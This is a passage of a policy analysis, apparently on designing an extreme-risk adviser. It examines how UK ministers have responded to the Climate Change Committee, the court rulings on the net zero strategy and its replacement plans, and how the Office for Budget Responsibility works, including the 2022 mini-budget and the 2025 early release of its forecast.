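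Comparisons between years also need care. In 2024 the committee found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed for 2030, as ministers acknowledged in the UK Government's *Accelerating to net zero*. The share had risen to 44 per cent in 2026. The increase is probably real, because the committee estimated that credible and fairly low-risk plans would cut about 11 million tonnes more than a year earlier. But the government had replaced its plan in the meantime, so the committee warned that the risk scores for individual sectors were not directly comparable.

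The sixth carbon budget shows the advantage of scoring policies instead of adding up what ministers say those policies will achieve. On paper, the government's plan meets the budget, partly by assuming that engineered removals, technologies that take carbon dioxide out of the air, will increase rapidly to about 17 million tonnes a year. The committee found significant risks or insufficient plans for 94 per cent of that amount.

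The method depends on having a total to divide up. Without the figure of 157 million tonnes, the committee could still call a policy weak, but it couldn't say how much the weakness mattered. An adviser on pandemics or blackouts would have to find a substitute for that total.

### What ministers did with the recommendations

Ministers have kept to the duty to reply, though not always on time. The UK Government's *Government responses to the Committee on Climate Change (CCC) annual progress reports* (2016), which officials keep up to date, lists a reply to every report from 2019 to 2025. The reply to the 2024 report described what the new government had done in its first five months, which suggests it was published around December, two months after the usual date. It is unclear whether ministers published the reply due in October 2026. Coverage of their dispute with the committee that November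 does not mention one.

The reply of October 2025 addresses each of the committee's ten priority actions, then each recommendation in a table that takes up more than 100 pages for central government alone. A much shorter reply would probably have satisfied the Act. But a full set of answers can commit the government to a lot or a little, and what happened afterwards is a better guide to its commitment.

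The committee had asked for rules to keep new homes off the gas grid. The government replied rather vaguely that a future standard would "help make" heat pumps the best option. In March 2026, however, it made regulations requiring low-carbon heating in all new buildings in England and Wales. They take effect in 2027, with a 12-month transition period.

The committee's top priority was cheaper electricity, since high prices discourage people from replacing gas boilers. Ministers said they would set out plans "in due course", and the 2025 Budget then removed some policy costs from bills, partly by ending the Energy Company Obligation. This partly fulfilled the recommendation on electricity prices but made another harder to achieve, because the scheme had paid for about a third of the heat pumps installed in existing homes over three years. Installations in existing homes grew by 56 per cent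 in 2024 but by only 7 per cent in 2025, and the committee blamed the slowdown on fewer installations under the scheme.

The government's reply was weakest on public buildings. The committee wanted a comprehensive programme to stop schools, hospitals and offices burning fossil fuels. Ministers offered £255 million for solar panels, which are useful but do not replace fossil-fuel boilers, and said that existing grants would run until 2027/28. They had already decided to close the grant scheme, and by June 2026 there was no dedicated money to follow it. The previous government had expected later rounds of the scheme to cut emissions by 2.4 million tonnes a year by 2030.

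The committee keeps a recommendation's original number when it repeats it, so the numbering gives a rough count of repeated recommendations. Its 2026 priority actions for the UK government cite 19 recommendations, ten of which date from 2025. It also repeated 29 recommendations that the governments of Wales and Northern Ireland had not fully delivered. These figures make the governments' record look somewhat worse than it was, because a government may have done most of what a repeated recommendation asks, and a year is a short time to change a heating market.

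### Flights and lifestyles

Ministers from both main parties have rejected advice most directly when it would limit what people do. Replying to the 2023 report, Rishi Sunak's government told the committee that "we have to be realistic" and rejected measures that would force families into "costly and burdensome changes to their lifestyles". Holder reported in *'We have to be realistic'* that ministers still insisted they could meet every climate target.

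The Labour government took a similar position on flying, in gentler language. In its October 2025 reply, it claimed that aviation could reach net zero by 2050 through new fuels, technology and carbon pricing, "without the need to limit demand". The committee still asks for a fallback, including ways to manage demand, in case those measures are late.

The government consulted the committee on a third runway at Heathrow. The UK Government's *Letter to the Climate Change Committee* (2025), dated 25 November, refers to the Chancellor's promise to engage the committee on how airport expansion could be consistent with the net zero framework, a narrower question than whether to expand the airport. The Climate Change Committee's *Publications* page lists a June 2026 letter to the Transport Secretary on the draft airports policy, sent three months before the committee publicly warned about the expansion.

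The Environmental Audit Committee took evidence from the climate advisers in September 2026. Its agenda, *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026), included the risks of relying on technology instead of changes in behaviour, and the chances of direct limits on demand for flights. A clear refusal from the government can be more useful to Parliament than a promise to publish a strategy later.

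### Scotland's 2030 target

Scotland went further than refusing individual measures by repealing its 2030 emissions target. In 2019 the Scottish Parliament set a legal target of cutting emissions by 75 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, although the committee had advised 70 per cent. In March 2024 the committee said the target was out of reach, and the following month the Scottish Government announced that it would drop it. That autumn the Scottish Parliament passed a law replacing its yearly targets with five-year carbon budgets.

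This could be seen as the committee doing its job. Ministers could no longer pretend that the policies matched the target, and a government that is certain to miss a target has little reason to try harder. But once the committee had called the target unachievable, ministers could also present its repeal as following the evidence, even though they had helped to make it unachievable by acting too slowly.

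Keeping quiet wouldn't avoid this problem, but an adviser could reduce it by warning early, while ministers still have time to catch up, and by recommending a replacement target when it gives up on the old one.

Scottish emissions have more than halved since 1990, so Scotland had made substantial progress when it abandoned its unusually demanding target date. The advisory cycle also continued. The committee published another report on Scotland in February 2026, and the Scottish Government laid a response under its own duty in section 9(3) of the Climate Change (Scotland) Act 2009.

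### Distant targets and near-term measures

Ministers across the UK have accepted distant targets more readily than measures that would take effect while they were still in office. Ministers who approved the seventh budget in 2026 knew that at least two general elections would come before it began, but they would face complaints much sooner if they made boilers or flights more expensive.

Ministers have adopted some near-term measures with enthusiasm, so timing doesn't fully explain their choices. The latest auction for renewable power secured a record 8.4 gigawatts of offshore wind, and peatland restoration rose by 26 per cent in 2025. Neither requires most households to change anything. The measures ministers resist tend to be both immediate and visible to voters or a well-organised industry. This judgement rests on a handful of prominent cases, and a full count of the committee's recommendations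 might weaken it.

If the same thing happened with extreme risks, ministers might promise that the country would be ready for a pandemic by 2040 but decline to pay for this year's stockpile. An adviser would need to set early, dated steps towards any long-term goal and report on those.

Electric car policy is a current test of the committee's influence. In June 2026 the committee said it was "essential" that the government's review of the Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate, which sets yearly sales targets for carmakers, not lead to more concessions. In August ministers opened a consultation on lowering the 2030 target from 80 per cent of new cars to as little as 50 per cent, according to LBC's *Electric vehicle 2030 target set to be watered down*. The government had just approved the seventh carbon budget, but Andy Burnham had become Prime Minister by then, so new leadership may explain part of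 the change.

Ministers from all four UK governments had previously asked the committee for its view on amending the rules, and Topping told them in *CCC response to Secretary of State for Transport on the VETS Order* that market conditions for electric cars were positive. He was more pointed in his public letter of 18 November 2026, reminding the Transport Secretary that electric vehicles provide the largest share of emissions cuts in the government's plan up to 2037, so lower sales targets would make the sixth carbon budget harder and more expensive to meet.

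Carmakers are closer to meeting the mandate than their electric sales suggest, because the rules let them make up part of the gap with credits for selling lower-emission petrol cars and hybrids. Electric models made up 26.6 per cent of new cars in the first ten months of 2026, against a headline target of 33 per cent. Primary Ignition's *CCC tells Transport Secretary that weakening the ZEV mandate would likely breach* reported that companies face fines of £12,000 for each car by which they fall short, but the committee noted in June that no manufacturer had yet paid a penalty. Topping argued that sales were growing faster than the mandate required.

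The letter also proposed changes that could help British manufacturers without lowering the target. Plug-in hybrids earn credits based on official tests that understate their real emissions, and brands that entered the British market from 2024 onwards get a more lenient starting point. Many of these brands are Chinese, and Topping thought the rules were "effectively subsidising" their hybrids, according to Auto Express' *ZEV Mandate rules are playing into China's hands, Government told*. He wanted ministers to correct the emissions assumption and tighten the starting point for newcomers.

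Mike Hawes, the chief executive of the car industry's trade body, answered that the committee was ignoring the cost of the targets, including "billions in unsustainable discounts" by manufacturers. He has a point about manufacturers' costs, because the committee's estimate that a typical household could save about £800 a year by switching to an electric car does not show whether carmakers can afford to sell enough of them.

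The government must reply to the yearly progress report but not to a letter like this one, so ministers can answer it however they choose. According to Eastern Eye, they aim to announce a decision by the end of 2026, with any changes applying from 2027. If they cut the 2030 target to 50 per cent and keep the 2035 deadline, carmakers will have to go from 50 to 100 per cent in five years.

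## Enforcement in the courts

Courts cannot make ministers follow the Climate Change Committee's advice, for example on boilers or flights. But campaigners can ask a court to decide whether ministers have carried out their duties under the Climate Change Act, and the government has lost two such cases in the High Court.

Both cases concerned what ministers must do once a carbon budget is law. Section 13 of the Act places a continuous duty on the Secretary of State, the minister responsible, to prepare policies that he or she "considers will enable" the country to meet its carbon budgets. Section 14 requires a report to Parliament after each new budget, setting out the policies and when they should take effect.

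### What a judge can review

The word "considers" leaves the main judgement to the minister. A judge asks whether the minister applied the right legal test, had the information the decision obviously required, and drew a conclusion the evidence could support. In *Friends of the Earth Ltd v Secretary of State for Business* (Holgate, 2022), the judge repeated an earlier ruling that a court "is not responsible for making political, social, or economic choices". Judges also give ministers more latitude on predictions that rest on scientific or technical expertise, such as emissions forecasts.

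The committee's advice has little legal force at this stage. In 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by the campaign group Global Feedback about diet and climate change. As Sheldon (2024) summarised the ruling in *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security*, the second High Court case, ministers preparing policies under section 13 do not have to take the committee's advice into account, and do not need a strong reason to depart from it. The appeal judges found it "telling" that Parliament had not imposed a duty to consider the advice. Section 9 does impose that duty when ministers set the level of a carbon budget.

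### The Net Zero Strategy

The government published its Net Zero Strategy on 19 October 2021 to show how it would meet the carbon budgets up to 2037. Three groups challenged it: Friends of the Earth, the environmental law charity ClientEarth, and Good Law Project, which campaigns through litigation.

Officials had estimated the effect of every policy they could quantify. They expected emissions of 202 million tonnes a year during the sixth budget, from 2033 to 2037, which allowed only 193 million. The quantified policies would therefore deliver about 95 per cent of the necessary cuts, and only if the government carried them out in full. Officials judged that other policies, and further work on some of the quantified ones, would close the gap.

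The minister who had to approve the strategy had been in the job for a month. He received the advice on a Friday evening and was asked to approve the strategy by ten o'clock on Monday morning. The advice included the 95 per cent figure and a 42-page list showing which policies officials had quantified. It left out how much each of those policies would contribute, although officials had those numbers. It also left out which policies would fill the gap and whether anyone had calculated their effect.

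Mr Justice Holgate held that this breached section 13. Without the missing figures, the minister could not tell whether the strategy depended too heavily on a few uncertain policies, or whether 95 per cent was too optimistic.

Parliament learned even less, because the published strategy left out the 95 per cent figure, which the government first disclosed in its defence to the court claim. Its lawyers argued that section 14 required ministers only to tell Parliament what their policies were. Holgate disagreed, ruling that the report must explain how the policies would meet the budgets and give figures for individual policies where officials had them. The government's reports in 2009 and 2011 included such figures, but its 2017 strategy apparently did not, and the judge could find no clear reason for the change.

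The claimants lost their most ambitious argument, that the quantified policies had to add up to 100 per cent of the cuts. Holgate said a minister may rely on judgement for the rest, but a larger gap needs a more convincing explanation.

Holgate did not quash the strategy. The claimants had not asked him to, and they thought much of it commendable. The High Court's order, *R (Friends of the Earth Limited) v Secretary of State for Business* (2022), declared that ministers had breached both sections and required them to lay a proper report before Parliament by 31 March 2023. The government had offered to act "as soon as reasonably practicable" and wanted up to a year. Two of the claimants wanted a four-month deadline, and Holgate allowed just over eight months. Ministers later said they would drop their appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *R (oao Friends of the Earth) v. Secretary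 of State for Business*.

Both sides could find support in the Climate Change Committee's assessment, published a week after the strategy. The committee called the strategy "ambitious and comprehensive" and said it fulfilled the government's duty under the Act to present policies. It also complained that ministers had not quantified the effect of each policy, which made the risks hard to assess. The committee had asked for this information in its 2020 advice on the sixth budget.

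Holgate gave "considerable weight" to the committee's advice and to its complaint about the missing figures, but said that an expert body's role is not to give opinions on the law. In effect, he accepted the committee's view of what a workable plan needs but rejected its view that this plan was lawful. An adviser's published criticism can therefore help claimants even when the adviser has broadly praised the government.

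### The replacement plan

The government published its replacement, the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan, at the end of March 2023. This time it listed the savings it expected from each quantified policy. The same three groups went back to court, and the case was now about whether the minister, Grant Shapps, had good grounds to believe the figures.

Sheldon traced what officials had told Shapps. In November 2022, when Shapps was new to the post, they gave him a chart showing how confident they were in the planned savings. They had medium confidence or better in just over half of the savings needed for the sixth budget, and low or very low confidence in the rest. Later that month they warned him that the quantified share could slip from 95 per cent to about 85 per cent.

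In March 2023 officials asked the energy secretary to approve a plan whose quantified policies covered 97 per cent of the required emissions cuts. Their briefing papers described the risks to each policy in words but left out the confidence ratings. Officials told him that the total depended on the government delivering the package "in full", which they advised was a reasonable expectation. Yet the environment department had told colleagues that its figures mostly represented "maximum feasible savings rather than a likely scenario".

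Chris Thompson, a senior official, told the court that the advice had not meant every policy would succeed, because some would do better than expected and others worse. Mr Justice Sheldon thought Shapps would naturally have read the advice as a promise about every policy. The government's barrister accepted that some policies would fall short, so Shapps had made his decision on a mistaken view of the facts. Sheldon called the decision irrational, in the legal sense that the evidence did not justify the conclusion.

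Sheldon's second reason, according to Linklaters' *UK High Court rules approval of government's carbon budget delivery plan*, was that if Shapps had in fact expected some policies to fall short, he lacked the information to tell which ones. Sheldon did not require officials to use confidence ratings. They could present the risks however they liked, as long as they did not mislead the minister or omit something important.

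The committee's work featured again. Lord Deben, who had chaired it until 2023, gave a witness statement for Friends of the Earth. He said the plan left no room for anything to go wrong, and found it "surprising" that Shapps had not received a rating for each policy. Local Government Lawyer's *Campaign groups lodge judicial review challenge over Carbon Budget Delivery Plan* reported that the claimants also cited the committee's June 2023 report, which had found credible plans for less than 20 per cent of the necessary cuts. The committee's evidence helped to show why the assumption mattered, but it was probably not decisive, because Sheldon based his finding of irrationality on the government's own briefings.

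The claimants won on four of their five grounds. Leigh Day (2024), solicitors for Friends of the Earth, reported that the government had to lay a new report before Parliament within twelve months.

### The third plan and a human rights claim

The new plan came out on 29 October 2025, almost six months after the court's original deadline. edie's *UK Government hopes to avoid another legal challenge with refreshed net-zero strategy* reported the government's claim that the plan covered 96 per cent of the cuts needed by 2030.

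In *We're taking the UK government over its net zero strategy*, ClientEarth asked for more openness about the risk to individual policies. The 2023 plan had described risks only by sector. Thompson had defended that choice in court, arguing that officials would be more guarded about risks if they knew the public would read their assessments. This worry is reasonable, and it would be greater for a body that examined plans for dealing with blackouts or attacks.

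Nobody seems to have challenged the October 2025 plan under sections 13 and 14 so far. The more recent litigation relies on human rights law instead. Good Law Project's *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (2026) sets out a claim from February 2026 in which the claimants ask only for declarations. Before the case began, the government objected that the claimants were really attacking either a failure to legislate, which the Human Rights Act does not let them challenge, or the Climate Change Act itself, which they were too late to challenge. It also said they were not "victims", as human rights law requires. It is unclear how far the claim has progressed. The objections show how much easier it is to sue a minister for breaking a specific duty than to argue that the duty should have been stronger.

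### The adaptation programme

Friends of the Earth lost a different case in October 2024, over the government's third programme for adapting to a warmer climate. Section 58 of the Act requires such programmes. They must set out the government's objectives, its policies for meeting them and the timescales, according to Cedrec's *Challenge to Government’s climate change adaptation programme fails* (2024). Ministers choose the objectives, and the Act sets no equivalent of a carbon budget, partly because adaptation is much harder to measure than emissions.

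Kevin Jordan, who had lost his home to coastal erosion, and Doug Paulley, a wheelchair user at risk from overheating in heatwaves, joined the claim. Mr Justice Chamberlain gave permission for three of their grounds but dismissed the claim, as Local Government Lawyer's *High Court dismisses challenge over Government climate change plan* reported. A barrister's note on the ruling, *Challenge to Government’s climate change adaptation programme fails* (Kohli, 2024), highlighted the latitude that courts give ministers in such cases.

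The adaptation claim probably failed partly because the claimants had no numerical legal cap to point to. In the two emissions cases, the claimants could compare the government's own estimate with a legal cap and ask how the minister expected to close the gap. The facts and the judge also differed, so a single failed claim can't prove that the lack of a cap was the reason.

The claimants applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 1 July 2025. The Climate Litigation Database's *R(Friends of the Earth Ltd, Mr Kevin Jordan and Mr Doug Paulley)* lists the right to life, respect for private and family life, and protection of property among the rights they rely on. If they win, judges might be able to use the right to life to review preparations for other disasters, whatever the terms of the British statute, but this possibility is too uncertain to design an adviser around.

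### Which duties a court can enforce

The Climate Change Act contains several kinds of duty, and judges have treated them very differently.

| Duty on ministers | What a judge can check | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for rejecting the advised carbon budget (section 9) | Whether ministers considered the advice and published reasons | Ministers have rarely departed from the advice |
| Prepare policies to meet the budgets (section 13) | Whether the minister had the necessary information and reasoned soundly from it | Government lost in 2022 and 2024 |
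| Report the policies to Parliament (section 14) | Whether the report explains, with figures, how the policies will meet the budgets | Government lost in 2022 |
| Reply to the committee's yearly report (section 37) | Whether ministers replied, and perhaps whether they explained enough | A remark by Holgate in 2022 |
| Publish an adaptation programme (section 58) | Whether it contains objectives, policies and timescales | Government won in 2024 |

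Holgate's remark about section 37 could matter for any adviser whose only protection is a duty to reply. He said that explanation and quantitative analysis were "essential" to these replies, as well as to the reports they answer. This suggests that a reply that only thanked the adviser might be unlawful, even though section 37 sets no standard for the quality of a reply. But the case was about other sections, so later judges need not follow him on this.

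The government lost where Parliament had given ministers a clearly defined task. Holgate relied heavily on this, holding that ministers needed numerical analysis because the Act expressed its targets in numbers. The committee's advice helped show what the government's work lacked, but each breach the court found was of the minister's own duty.

An extreme-risk statute that required ministers only to "have regard" to an adviser's recommendations would give judges little to enforce. A minister could comply by reading the advice, considering it properly and rejecting it. If the minister had ignored it, a judge could send the decision back, but the minister could then consider the advice and make the same decision. Courts can also refuse a remedy where the minister would very probably have made the same decision anyway. Shapps's department did not make that argument at the 2024 hearing, but it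 might help a minister with a long record of rejecting an adviser's recommendations.

A stronger statute would set a result for each named risk, such as keeping hospitals running through a week without grid electricity, and require ministers to prepare a plan they believe will achieve it by a fixed date. They would also have to explain to Parliament what each measure in the plan contributes. A judge could check most of this without deciding whether the plan was wise. If Parliament could not agree on the results, it could still set dates and list the plans it wanted. These requirements would be easy to enforce, but a minister could meet every deadline with plans that would fail in an emergency.

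### Longer documents

Both times the campaigners won, the court ordered the government to write another report. The third plan came four years after the first. That delay is tolerable for a carbon budget that begins in 2033, but a pandemic could begin and end in that time.

The government's preparations for the 2023 plan partly support the complaint that litigation only produces longer documents. After the government lost the first case, officials asked for an account of the risk to every policy and supplied stock sentences in their guidance. For a policy with a medium rating, the guidance suggested ending by saying that the risks "appear resolvable based on the actions already underway". One entry gave the delivery risk as "uncertain" for farmers testing manure before they spread it, a measure that would save about 960 tonnes of emissions a year. Company boards wrote similar boilerplate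 under the corporate governance code.

The rulings may also have influenced the choice of policies. Officials preferred policies they could quantify, because relying on the others carried "increased legal risk". This encourages precision, but it could put ministers off research and other long-term work whose effects are hard to estimate.

Still, the extra detail was useful to people outside government. Deben told the court that the committee had given parts of the 2021 strategy the benefit of the doubt, and could no longer do so once the 2023 plan was more specific. The committee would also find it very difficult to score the government's plan as it does now without a figure for each policy. The second case made the government disclose its unpublished assessments of the risks to its policies, as Holder reported in *A big win for climate transparency*.

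It is much harder to show that the rulings cut emissions. The share of necessary cuts backed by credible plans more than doubled between the committee's 2023 and 2026 reports, though the figures are not strictly comparable. But the change in climate policy under the new government that took office in 2024 probably explains more of the improvement than the court orders do.

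## The Office for Budget Responsibility and the forecasts ministers need

Ministers could run a climate policy without the Climate Change Committee, but a Chancellor cannot set taxes and spending without a forecast of the economy and government revenue. In Britain the OBR provides the official forecast, which gives it more influence than its formal powers suggest, because a Chancellor who bypasses it has to present a Budget without that forecast.

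According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by MPs, only Belgium and the Netherlands have national bodies with the same responsibility for official fiscal forecasts as the OBR. Many similar bodies in other rich countries publish alternatives to the government's figures, and ministers can ignore these alternatives more easily.

### What the Act and the Charter require

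Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, the OBR must "examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances". It produces at least two forecasts each financial year, and at least once a year it checks the accuracy of its past forecasts and analyses the longer-term outlook. It has "complete discretion" over how it does this. The Treasury can give it guidance, for example on timing, through a Charter that the House of Commons must approve, but cannot use the Charter to dictate its methods.

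The Act also gives the OBR a right of access to any information held by ministers or departments that it reasonably needs, and lets it demand explanations from officials. The Charter adds that this covers policies still in development. Any other law that restricts disclosure overrides the right. This exception would matter much more to an adviser working on terrorism or sabotage.

In return, the OBR must take account of the government's policies but may not consider what any alternative would do. It can report that the Chancellor will probably miss a target, but it cannot suggest a better tax. The OBR could not lawfully make most of the recommendations that the Climate Change Committee makes. This restriction keeps it out of arguments about policy and probably makes ministers more willing to share their drafts.

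It also obliges the OBR to rely on ministers' stated intentions. After a transitional period, the government's debt target requires debt to be falling by the third year of the forecast, which moves forward with each new forecast. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) criticised this design because ministers can meet the target with promises they never fulfil. The OBR can judge that departments will overspend their budgets, but it cannot substitute its own guess about future policy. A pandemic adviser under the same restriction might have to assume that ministers would deliver a promised vaccine stockpile, even if they had dropped the promise twice before.

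The duty to use the OBR's forecasts or explain why not comes from HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility*. The government "retains the right to disagree" under the 2026 edition, as it did under the 2014 edition. Because the Treasury writes the Charter, a government with a Commons majority could remove this duty without amending the Act.

Two other parts of the Charter would be worth copying. If the OBR finds that welfare spending will break its cap, the Work and Pensions Secretary must propose savings or explain why the breach is justified, and MPs then vote on the response, normally within 28 sitting days. The Chancellor can suspend the government's fiscal rules in an emergency, but must ask the OBR how severe the shock is, justify the suspension to Parliament and later present a plan for ending it.

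### The October 2026 Budget

A forecast starts with what would happen if the Chancellor changed nothing. The OBR then adds the effects of new policies. For each one, officials prepare a costing, an estimate of what the policy will raise or cost, and the OBR says whether it agrees. It can also say that it had too little time or information to decide.

The Office for Budget Responsibility published this timetable for the latest round:

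| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 20 July | The OBR gives the incoming Chancellor a first assessment |
| 31 July | The government announces the Budget date |
| 8 September | The OBR completes its economic forecast without new policies |
| 18 September | It sends the Chancellor the full forecast, including tax and spending |
| 25 September | The Treasury sends a draft package of policies |
| 2 October | The OBR returns a quick estimate of the package's effects |
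| 9 October | The Treasury settles the measures that could affect the economic forecast |
| 16–20 October | The OBR returns updated forecasts, and the Treasury makes its last decisions |
| 22 October | The OBR completes the forecast and sends the Treasury a near-final report |
| 28 October | The Chancellor presents the Budget and the OBR publishes its report |

Most of the OBR's influence probably comes before publication. The estimate on 2 October showed the Chancellor the likely verdict while he still had a week to change the larger measures, without the OBR having to recommend anything.

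This can also lead ministers to adjust policy to suit a number. In March 2025, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, reportedly enlarged planned welfare cuts after seeing an OBR forecast. According to Diss Express' *OBR boss denies forecast drove welfare cut proposals*, Richard Hughes, then chair of the OBR, replied that Reeves could have met her rules without the £5 billion of cuts by accepting less headroom, the margin by which a Chancellor meets a target. Hughes was right that the choice was hers, but a Chancellor who has promised to keep a certain margin will be under pressure to find savings whenever the forecast gets worse.

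The margins are small compared with the uncertainty. The Chancellor's £15 billion margin in October 2026 applies to the government's main rule, which requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029/30. Total revenue and total spending will each exceed £1.5 trillion by the end of the forecast. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates could add £16 billion to the cost of government debt, more than the margin. The OBR considers its analysis of these uncertainties as important as the central forecast. An adviser on extreme risks would work with far less certain numbers, so a simple pass or fail would be even more misleading.

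The OBR also publishes an account of each forecast round. In October it couldn't certify one costing because ministers had changed the policy after the deadline, and they altered two other measures too late for the economic forecast. Its committee said it had received all the information it requested and that nobody had pressed it to change a conclusion. The OBR publishes a log of its substantive contact with ministers and their advisers. Any adviser could easily do the same, and it would make private pressure riskier for ministers.

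The OBR's influence on a particular Budget is easier to see than its influence on the public finances as a whole. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a former leader of the OBR hoped that it had improved decisions "at the margin", but accepted that nobody can know how high debt would be if chancellors had kept control of the forecast.

### The mini-budget of September 2022

On 23 September 2022, less than three weeks after Liz Truss became Prime Minister, her Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced a "mini-budget" with tax cuts that would eventually cost about £45 billion a year. The OBR had prepared a draft forecast for him and offered to update it, but he went ahead without commissioning a forecast.

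Investors sold government bonds, known as gilts. When a gilt's price falls, its yield rises, which makes new government borrowing more expensive. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from a little under 4 per cent before the announcement to about 5 per cent on 28 September. That day the Bank of England said it would buy long-dated gilts, and the yield dropped by about a percentage point. The Bank bought about £19 billion of gilts before it stopped on 14 October. Truss dismissed Kwarteng the same day. His successor reversed most of the tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

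The Institute for Government argued that going ahead without a forecast undermined the credibility of Britain's economic institutions. But a large part of the fall in gilt prices came from pension funds, so the events are weaker evidence than people often claim that ignoring the OBR is disastrous.

Many of these funds had borrowed money to hold more gilts, so that their assets would move in line with the pensions they had promised. Suppose a fund holds £100 of gilts, bought with £30 of its own money and £70 of debt. If gilts lose 20 per cent of their value, the holding is worth £80 and the fund's own stake falls to £10. To restore its original ratio of debt to assets, the fund must find new cash or sell about £47 of gilts. When many funds sell at once, prices fall further, which forces them to sell more.

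Bank of England staff later estimated that forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall in gilt prices. Their estimate is supported by the sharp drop in yields when the Bank stepped in, before the government had withdrawn any of the tax cuts.

The tax cuts were the obvious trigger for the selling, although interest rates were rising around the world and the Bank had confirmed plans the day before the mini-budget to sell some of its own gilts. The effect of the missing forecast is much harder to judge. An OBR report would probably have shown a large increase in borrowing, which could also have alarmed investors. But its absence left them to guess at the figures and suggested that ministers did not want to hear them. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites evidence that independent fiscal bodies reduce government borrowing costs, so the absence probably did some harm.

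A forecast might have been most useful to Kwarteng himself, because he would have seen the projected borrowing in private and could have reduced the package before announcing it. The forecast would have done nothing about the pension funds' debts, which were a matter for financial regulators.

### The 2024 Act and its trigger

Reeves responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which came into force that October. If ministers plan to announce a "fiscally significant" measure to the House of Commons, the Treasury must first ask the OBR for a forecast that includes its effects. If the Treasury does not, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee that it considers the measure significant and prepare a report with a costing as soon as it reasonably can.

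The Charter sets the threshold at 1 per cent of GDP in any year of the forecast, or about £30 billion when ministers introduced the bill, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Budget Responsibility Bill introduced into Parliament* (2024). Ministers can't avoid the threshold by splitting a package into smaller announcements or by offsetting tax cuts with savings, because the OBR totals costs and savings separately. The mini-budget's tax cuts would easily have exceeded it.

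The law should make a repeat less likely. The Institute for Government expects it to prevent one, but a Chancellor could still break the duty and make the announcement before the OBR reported. In 2022 the Bank had to intervene within five days, while the OBR normally gets ten weeks' notice of a forecast. The law therefore works mainly as a deterrent, since few chancellors would want the OBR to tell MPs they had avoided scrutiny.

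The Act exempts temporary measures taken in response to an emergency. The Charter defines "temporary" as intended to end within two years and requires the Treasury to say why the situation is an emergency. If the OBR reasonably disagrees, it can prepare a report anyway. This improves on the urgency exception for social security regulations, which ministers invoke on their own judgement.

An extreme-risk adviser could have a similar trigger. A government that planned to close a vaccine factory or run down a stockpile above a certain size would have to ask for an assessment first, and the adviser could begin one if the government did not. This would make existing protections harder to remove quietly, though it would not help with plans that ministers never make.

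### The early release and its consequences

On 26 November 2025, people outside the OBR opened its forecast before the Chancellor had delivered the Budget. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) attributes this to a website configuration error that left the document without proper protection, and acknowledges that the mistake seriously disrupted the Budget statement. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned on 1 December.

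The OBR's non-executive members, who oversee its work, led a rapid investigation but did not have time to examine earlier releases in depth. They recommended an urgent forensic review. Hansard's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts* (2025) records that James Murray, a Treasury minister, promised this review in the Commons on the day Hughes resigned. The National Cyber Security Centre completed the review. The OBR now publishes its market-sensitive reports on GOV.UK, where the Treasury published the March 2026 forecast on its behalf.

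GOV.UK is more secure, but relying on the Treasury to release a judgement on its own plans is not ideal. The danger is probably small, because the Act still requires the OBR to publish its reports and any delay would be obvious. A similar mistake by an adviser on extreme risks could expose weaknesses in the electricity grid, so that adviser would need good security from the start.

The Treasury did not begin recruiting a new chair until 20 February, according to evidence to the Treasury Committee (2026). Jonathan Haskel was appointed in July, after the committee, which has a legal veto, consented. In the meantime, the two remaining members of the Budget Responsibility Committee led the OBR and produced a forecast on time. Unlike the American nuclear safety board, the OBR kept its powers during a vacancy, which lasted more than seven months.

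Reeves also wanted the OBR to produce two forecasts a year but assess the government against the fiscal rules only once, as the International Monetary Fund had recommended. The Treasury Committee's *Changes to OBR legislation* (2026), a letter to her in January, pointed out that both the Act and the Charter still required two assessments. Reeves answered that she would amend the Act through the Finance Bill, and Parliament passed the change. When the Commons debated the revised Charter on 24 February, a minister said that the spring forecast would continue but that the government would not normally respond to it with new tax or spending policies, according to Hansard's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

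This seems a reasonable trade. A Chancellor with a small margin no longer has to adjust policy every six months to keep it, and the spring forecast still contains the figures outside economists need to do the test themselves. But the case shows that ministers can change an adviser's duties through a bill the government has to pass anyway.

By late 2026 the OBR had kept most of its role after the episode. In September the Treasury Committee rejected calls for fundamental reform, while critics were blaming the OBR for limits on spending. In November the Chancellor approved Ciaran Martin, the cyber security expert who had advised the first investigation, as a member of the OBR's Oversight Board (ABC Money, *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board*, 2026).

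### The fiscal risks reports

The OBR already does some work on extreme risks. According to Wikipedia's *Office for Budget Responsibility*, Parliament approved a Charter in October 2015 that required the OBR to report on fiscal risks at least every two years and the government to respond formally within a year. The OBR published the first report in July 2017. It has since combined these reports with its long-term projections, and the current Charter requires the Treasury to respond to the combined report within a year.

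The reports describe how events outside the central forecast could damage the public finances. The 2021 report covered the Covid-19 pandemic, climate change and the cost of government debt, and the 2022 report covered threats including cyber-attacks. In July 2025 the OBR examined pensions, the government's assets and debts, and climate change, including the damage a warmer climate would do to the economy. It also updates a register of other risks every two years.

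The OBR is the nearest British case of a statutory adviser on extreme risks whose reports the government must answer. The government's replies have had some effect on financial management. In its first reply, in July 2018, the Treasury described tighter controls on guarantees and other commitments that might cost it money later. That autumn it also decided to reduce the share of new government debt linked to inflation, a type of debt the OBR had identified as a growing danger.

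There is little sign that any reply led a department to enlarge a stockpile or rewrite an emergency plan. The OBR had published two of these reports before Covid-19, and the government still had no plan for supporting the economy through a pandemic. The OBR shared in the Treasury's failure. It tested the public finances against a recession in 2017 and against leaving the European Union without a deal in 2019, but did not examine pandemics fully until after one had happened. The OBR had complete discretion over its subjects and still overlooked the same danger as ministers, so an extreme-risk adviser should probably have to cover every top-tier threat on a fixed cycle.

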